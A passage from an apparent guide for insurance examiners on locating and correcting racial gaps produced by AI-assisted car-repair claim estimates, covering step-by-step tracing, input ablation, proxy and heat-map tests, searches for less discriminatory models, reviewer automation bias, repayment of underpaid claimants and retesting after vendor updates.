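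## Finding the cause of a gap and correcting it

In the earlier worked example, first estimates averaged 90% of repair cost for Black claimants and 94% for white claimants. Before an examiner can tell the insurer what to change, she has to find which step of the workflow produces the gap and which input to that step causes it.

### Tracing the gap step by step

She starts by recalculating the two averages after every step for which the insurer kept a figure:

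| After this step | Black claimants | White claimants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo model lists parts and hours, priced at a standard rate | 93% | 95% | 2 points |
| Software applies the local labour rate | 93% | 95% | 2 points |
| Software blends in past payments from the ZIP code (first estimate) | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| Adjuster reviews the estimate | 90.5% | 95% | 4.5 points |
| Insurer pays supplements | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

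In this example, the photo model and the blending each account for half of the gap in first estimates, and labour rates add nothing. Adjusters then widen the gap by raising white claimants' estimates by one point and Black claimants' by half a point.

Every row has to cover the same claims. If a claimant gives up after a fraud referral and her claim drops out of the later rows, the gap can shrink simply because the set of claims has changed.

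The effect of one step can also depend on another. To check this, the examiner can replace one component and keep the rest unchanged, a method that *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* suggests for tracing changes in insurers' reserves. She would replace the photo model's parts list with one written by an independent appraiser, then rerun the later steps. If the gap in first estimates falls from four points to two, the result matches the table. If it falls to one, the photo model's errors were also increasing the gap that blending adds.

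### Removing one input at a time

Next the auditor re-runs the claims with one input removed, such as ZIP code. Giving every claim the same typical ZIP code is better than leaving the field blank, because the software may treat a missing address as suspicious.

This test can fail when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the software takes $60 off whenever either the photo's background or the ZIP code points to a poorer area. For claimants who live in such areas, the background is right 80% of the time and the ZIP code 90% of the time, and their errors are independent:

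| What the software receives | Share of these claimants who lose $60 |
|---|---|
| Background and ZIP code | 98% |
| ZIP code only | 90% |
| Background only | 80% |
| Neither | 0% |

An examiner who removes related inputs one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters much. She should therefore also remove them together, for example the address, the map coordinates in the photo file, the name of the body shop and the photo's background.

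### Testing whether an input works as a proxy

The simplest test for a proxy is to measure how well an input predicts race among claimants who have stated their race. Race estimated with BIFSG isn't suitable for testing ZIP codes, because BIFSG already uses the address. An input can predict race without affecting the claim estimate, so its effect on the estimate also needs to be tested.

Another test checks whether an input's weight in a regression changes when the analyst adds race. Huang and Hooker's corrected version uses the company's own prices. In claims, the same approach can miss an obvious proxy.

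Suppose adjusters once paid white drivers $2,000 and Black drivers $1,900 for the same repair. Black drivers make up three-quarters of drivers in poorer areas and a quarter elsewhere. Past payments therefore average $1,925 in poorer areas and $1,975 elsewhere, so a regression on area alone gives poorer areas a weight of −$50. When the analyst adds race, the weight on area falls to zero and Black drivers get a weight of −$100, which shows that area was only a proxy for race.

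Software trained on these payments without race learns to take $50 off in poorer areas. If the examiner runs the test on the software's estimates, the weight on area is −$50 both before and after she adds race, because area fully explains the estimates. She should therefore also run the test on the payments that trained the software. Testing the estimates is still useful when she doesn't know all of the software's inputs, because a change in the weight can then reveal a hidden input related to race.

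Huang and Hooker recommend repeating their main test within risk tiers and geographic segments when a company fails it. In a claims audit, this could show that nearly all of the gap comes from old cars.

The examiner can also test whether race can be predicted from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which an image or language model converts a photo or statement. An analyst trains a small separate model to predict race from those numbers, then checks its accuracy on claims it has not seen. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* recommends comparing predictions from the ordinary claim fields, the internal numbers, and both together. If the claims are split evenly between two racial groups and the three accuracies are 60%, 65% and 78%, neither source reveals much alone, but together they predict race more accurately, and the software that sets the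 payment has both.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that the software uses race, because the numbers may record the skin tone of a hand in the corner of the photo even if the pricing step doesn't use it. A prediction may also fail because the predictor missed information that a different one might find. The test is most useful for choosing which cues to vary in a paired test.

### Why heat maps are weak evidence

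A heat map colours the parts of a photo that most affected a model's output. A vendor might offer one that highlights the bumper but not the street as proof that the street made no difference.

One way to draw such a map is to cover a small patch of the photo, re-run the model, record the change in its output, and repeat for every patch. This has the same weakness as removing one input at a time, because covering one boarded-up window leaves the rest of the run-down street visible.

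Other maps trace the output back through the model's internal numbers. A vision transformer mixes information from across the photo, so these maps may show some of the street's influence as coming from the bumper.

A faint patch on the heat map can also change the estimate by hundreds of dollars if the software is close to its threshold for replacing a bumper instead of repairing it. A bright driveway is a good reason to run a paired test, but the test can still be worth running when the driveway is dark.

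### Fagan's proxy power test

Fagan proposes comparing whole models instead of judging inputs separately. If two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, Fagan thinks the law should favour the one with less "proxy power", meaning that race indirectly explains less of its outcome.

One way to measure a model's proxy power uses R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. If a lender's model explains 65% of the variation in loan repayment, and 70% once an analyst adds race, its proxy power is 5%. Fagan suggests that courts could eventually settle on a cap, perhaps 5%, below which they would ignore differences between models and companies could stop searching for better ones. Courts would then not have to argue over small differences that might be measurement error. Fagan also warns that R-squared can be misleading, for instance when comparing a model that has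 few variables with one that has many.

A more serious flaw is that this measure gives a perfect proxy a score of zero. In Fagan's own lending example, surname changes and joint bank accounts already explain all the variation in defaults, so adding marital status does not raise R-squared and the model appears to have no proxy power.

The same thing can happen in claims. Suppose again that adjusters paid $1,900 to Black drivers and $2,000 to white drivers for identical repairs. Each group files half of the claims, and ZIP code matches race 90% of the time. The analyst scores two models by how well they predict past payments:

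| Model | Variation explained | After adding race | Proxy power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Damage and ZIP code | 64% | 100% | 36% |

The model that repeats the underpayment does better on the test and also predicts past payments more accurately. Measuring both models against verified repair costs removes the problem, because the cost of a bumper does not depend on race. Fagan describes another version that multiplies each input's correlation with the trait by its importance to the prediction, then adds up the results. That version would catch the surname, but Fagan cautions that it can also be inaccurate.

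Some critics, including Hellman (2025) in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, doubt that statistics alone can define a proxy. Hellman criticizes Prince and Schwarcz, but the argument also applies to Fagan's R-squared measure. Hellman imagines a bank whose algorithm uses ZIP codes and, without knowing anyone's race, disproportionately denies loans to Black and Latino borrowers. ZIP code would still predict repayment after controlling for race, because it also reflects wealth and income, so it would not be a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition.

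Under an alternative definition, an input is a proxy if a history of discrimination explains its link to the trait. That covers the ZIP code but probably not the Facebook group for people with a genetic condition. Hellman concludes that the right definition depends on its purpose, since calling something a proxy means the law should treat it like the trait itself.

An examiner auditing repair estimates can avoid much of the dispute over what counts as a proxy by asking whether an input is relevant to what the insurer owes. The appearance of a street rarely is. The dispute matters more for fraud scores, because they are predictions.

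### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The last step of a disparate impact case is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model or procedure that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. An examiner who finds one can use it to show that the insurer's gap is avoidable.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, require that the alternative model can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap. This expectation has to concern future claims, because a model can fit past claims perfectly and still fail on new ones. For example, a table of the invoices for all past claims would have no error and no gap on those claims, but it could not value a new one. The examiner should therefore set aside some claims for testing, perhaps 1,000 with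 re-inspected damage, that nobody uses to build either model.

The difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model is a weak reason for insurers not to search for it, though they may object that the search never ends. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They also prove that a company with full information about the population can efficiently find a model close to the best.

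They tried a very simple search on data about who earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained each type of model on up to 100 random resamples of the data and picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups. They then compared it with the average version on new data:

| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in performance score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |
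| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest | −1.0 point | +1.2 points |

The random forest improved on both measures, while the logistic regression became less useful. On a smaller set of German credit data, where the original gap was tiny, no version reduced it significantly. In the random forest search, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore caution against punishing a company for rejecting a model that later turned out to be fairer.

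If an insurer tries 20 versions and one halves the gap without losing accuracy on the held-back claims, an alternative exists. If all 20 fail, there may still be one among the versions it didn't try. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test that allows for limited data and for outcomes missing for some people. That suits fraud screening, where insurers learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. But the test starts by assuming that no alternative exists, and a small sample can easily provide too little evidence to reject that assumption.

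### Auditing with little data or computing power

A plaintiff or a small insurance department may be unable to train a model as large as the insurer's. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating whether a better large model exists from a handful of small ones. The auditor needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of data that trained it. She then follows four steps:

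1. Train several small models to make the same yes-or-no decision, each with a different penalty for the gap between groups.
2. Plot each model's prediction error against its gap, and draw a curve through the best results. This curve, the Pareto frontier, gives the lowest error available at each gap.
3. Fit a formula to the curve.
4. Put the contested model's size and amount of data into the formula to predict the curve for large models.

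The formula has the form:

error(Δ) = C₁ + C₂ ÷ N^C₃ + C₂ ÷ D^C₄ + S(Δ)

Here Δ is the gap, N is the model's size, D is the number of training examples, and S is a curve with three more constants. The formula has seven constants in total, so as few as seven small models could be enough to fit it. Size and data are separate from the gap in the formula, so a larger model lowers the whole curve by the same amount.

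For example, suppose a model decides whether to refer claims for suspected fraud, with C₂ = 5, C₃ = 0.5 and a constant amount of data. The size term is 5 ÷ √10,000 = 0.05 for a small model with 10,000 parameters and 5 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.005 for a large one with a million. The large model's error should therefore be 0.045 lower at every gap. If small models reach an error of 0.345 with a gap of two percentage points, large ones should reach 0.300 with the same gap. An insurer whose large model has an error of 0.300 and a gap of six points could probably have found an equally accurate one with a gap of two points.

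Cen and colleagues call the method conservative. A small search rarely finds the best models, and the formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the true room for improvement should be at least as large as the estimate. But this holds only if the formula fits, and they found that several sets of constants could fit the same points.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 synthetic cases, each described by 20 numbers, and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. They did not test it on photos, real decisions or dollar amounts. For now, a result from this method is a good reason to make an insurer carry out a full search. Cen and colleagues suggest that plaintiffs could use such a result to support requests for more data if a court doesn't accept it as proof.

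### What each remedy breaks

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it breaks or leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crop photos to the damage | Cues from streets and driveways | Loses useful evidence, such as hail on the next roof |
| Price from a parts list | Dollar figures that vary with the setting | Leaves out any part that the model missed |
| Drop the address | Direct use of the neighbourhood | Loses local labour rates, and other inputs can replace it |
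| Retrain on verified repair costs | Underpayments learned from past adjusters | Underrepresents people who never repaired their cars |
| Adjust estimates by race | The average gap | Treats claimants differently by race |
| Add human review | Errors that reviewers notice | Costs time, and can add a gap of its own |

In the traced example, the insurer should stop blending in past payments, which would remove half of the gap. It could then crop the photos, price the repair from a parts list, and compare the new estimates with invoices to see how much of the other half remains.

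Dropping the address is often a weak remedy because machine-learning models can effectively reconstruct a forbidden trait from neutral inputs (*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, 2025). A better design gives the address only to a separate step that looks up the labour rate.

If the software has copied old underpayments, retraining it on repair costs deals with the cause. But *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* warns that an insurer's own data may be too sparse to correct what a general model learned elsewhere, especially about rare claims. The average error can fall while errors for some policyholders persist. An insurer with few old cars in its data may have to pay for extra inspections of them.

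Adjusting estimates by race is the crudest option. If an insurer added 4% to every estimate for a claimant labelled Black, the average gap would shrink, but a driver whose estimate was 20% too low would still be underpaid, and others would receive more than their repairs cost. BIFSG would also put some people in the wrong group.

Adjusting payments by race also carries considerable legal risk, because a white driver who was paid less for an identical dent could allege intentional discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1866. Cen and colleagues note that the risk of such suits after *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about a fire department's promotion tests, discourages employers from even looking for alternatives. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the US attorney general told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria can be unlawful proxies if they are meant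 to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. The memorandum was not about claims payments, but it suggests that federal enforcers would be hostile to an adjustment by race.

A less direct method includes race when training the model and then ignores it when valuing claims. In the example with the $1,900 and $2,000 payments, race would account for the whole difference, the weight on area would be zero, and the software would pay everyone the same amount. The insurer would still have to set that amount at the $2,000 repair cost, not the average of past payments. Fagan notes that this method works only under certain conditions and that scholars disagree about whether using race this way needs the same legal justification as affirmative action. The safest course is to use race only to find the error, then correct it for every claimant it affects.

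### Whether reviewers correct the software

Insurers often propose human review as a remedy, but reviewers may accept the software's figure without question, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An adjuster who can approve an estimate with one click but must justify every change in writing has the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

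Experts do better than casual participants but still make mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake 29 times and replacing a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The study reports the 38 new errors as a 7% rate of automation bias, but the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. That is a bad sign for adjusters with heavy caseloads, although the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

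*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little stake in the answer. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which is the best argument for relying on adjusters.

Other research suggests that the benefits of review may not last and that warnings don't help much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. Huang and Hooker cite an experiment in which people relied on biased emotion scores even after learning about the bias.

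None of these studies involved insurance adjusters, so an examiner should test the insurer's own staff. She can have the insurer plant 200 estimates with known errors among ordinary claims and count how many the adjusters correct. For another sample of claims, adjusters can write down their own estimates before they see the software's.

An auditor should compare the results of adjusters' reviews by group. Suppose the software underestimates 200 of every 1,000 claims by $300 for both Black and white claimants, an average shortfall of $60 per claim. If adjusters correct 70% of these errors for white claimants and 50% for Black claimants, the average shortfall drops to $18 for white claimants and $30 for Black claimants. The review reduces the shortfall for both groups but creates a $12 gap between them that was not in the software's estimates.

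### Reopening past claims

Fixing the software does not compensate people it has already underpaid. The insurer can use the model version recorded in each file to find the claims that the faulty software valued. It can then calculate each underpayment from the repair invoice or, if there is no invoice, by re-running the stored photos through the corrected software.

Suppose the original estimate was $4,700, the corrected figure is $5,000, the deductible is $500, and the insurer later paid a $100 supplement. The claimant has received $4,300 and should have received $4,500, so the insurer owes her $200, plus any interest that state law requires. The review should include claims that received no payment, because the software may have wrongly valued some of those losses below the deductible.

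The insurer should repay every underpaid claimant, not only those in the group with the larger average shortfall. This is fairer to individuals and avoids using race to decide who gets money. The insurer should also send the payments without waiting for complaints, because people who didn't dispute the first estimate may not respond to a letter either.

Insurers can fairly object that a re-run will produce some higher figures by chance. Setting a minimum difference, such as $50, and having a person check the largest changes would reduce that problem. Old claims may lack photos, and some claimants may have signed settlements that limit what they can recover. State law determines whether a department can order repayment and how far back. An insurer can still agree to repay claimants as part of resolving an examination.

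### Retesting after a vendor update

A correction can stop working when something changes, such as a software update. In the earlier example, the software had an 8% error on 9,500 newer cars and a 20% error on 500 older ones, for an overall error of 8.6%. If an update cuts the error on newer cars to 6% but raises it to 24% on older ones, the overall error falls to 6.9%. The vendor could truthfully announce an improvement even though owners of older cars were worse off.

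Before adopting an update, the insurer should run the old and new versions on the same set of claims and compare the errors for each group. The set should include claims with verified repair costs and the paired photos from earlier tests. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* says that an update can make a model more accurate and still change how much its internal numbers reveal about claimants. If those numbers feed a separate pricing model, the insurer may need to retrain it too.

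The insurer should repeat a smaller test on a schedule, perhaps monthly, even if the version number has not changed, because a provider can change a generative model's settings, including how much computation it uses, without changing the version name that customers see. The insurer should decide in advance how large a change in the gap will require a full audit. It should also replace some of the test claims each time so that nobody can tune the software to pass them.

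An insurer that switches vendors still needs to run a new test. Two vendors may build their products on the same underlying model, so the replacement can have the same fault. The insurer also needs a way to keep paying claims if the new version fails, such as returning to the old version or sending the affected claims to adjusters until the vendor fixes it.
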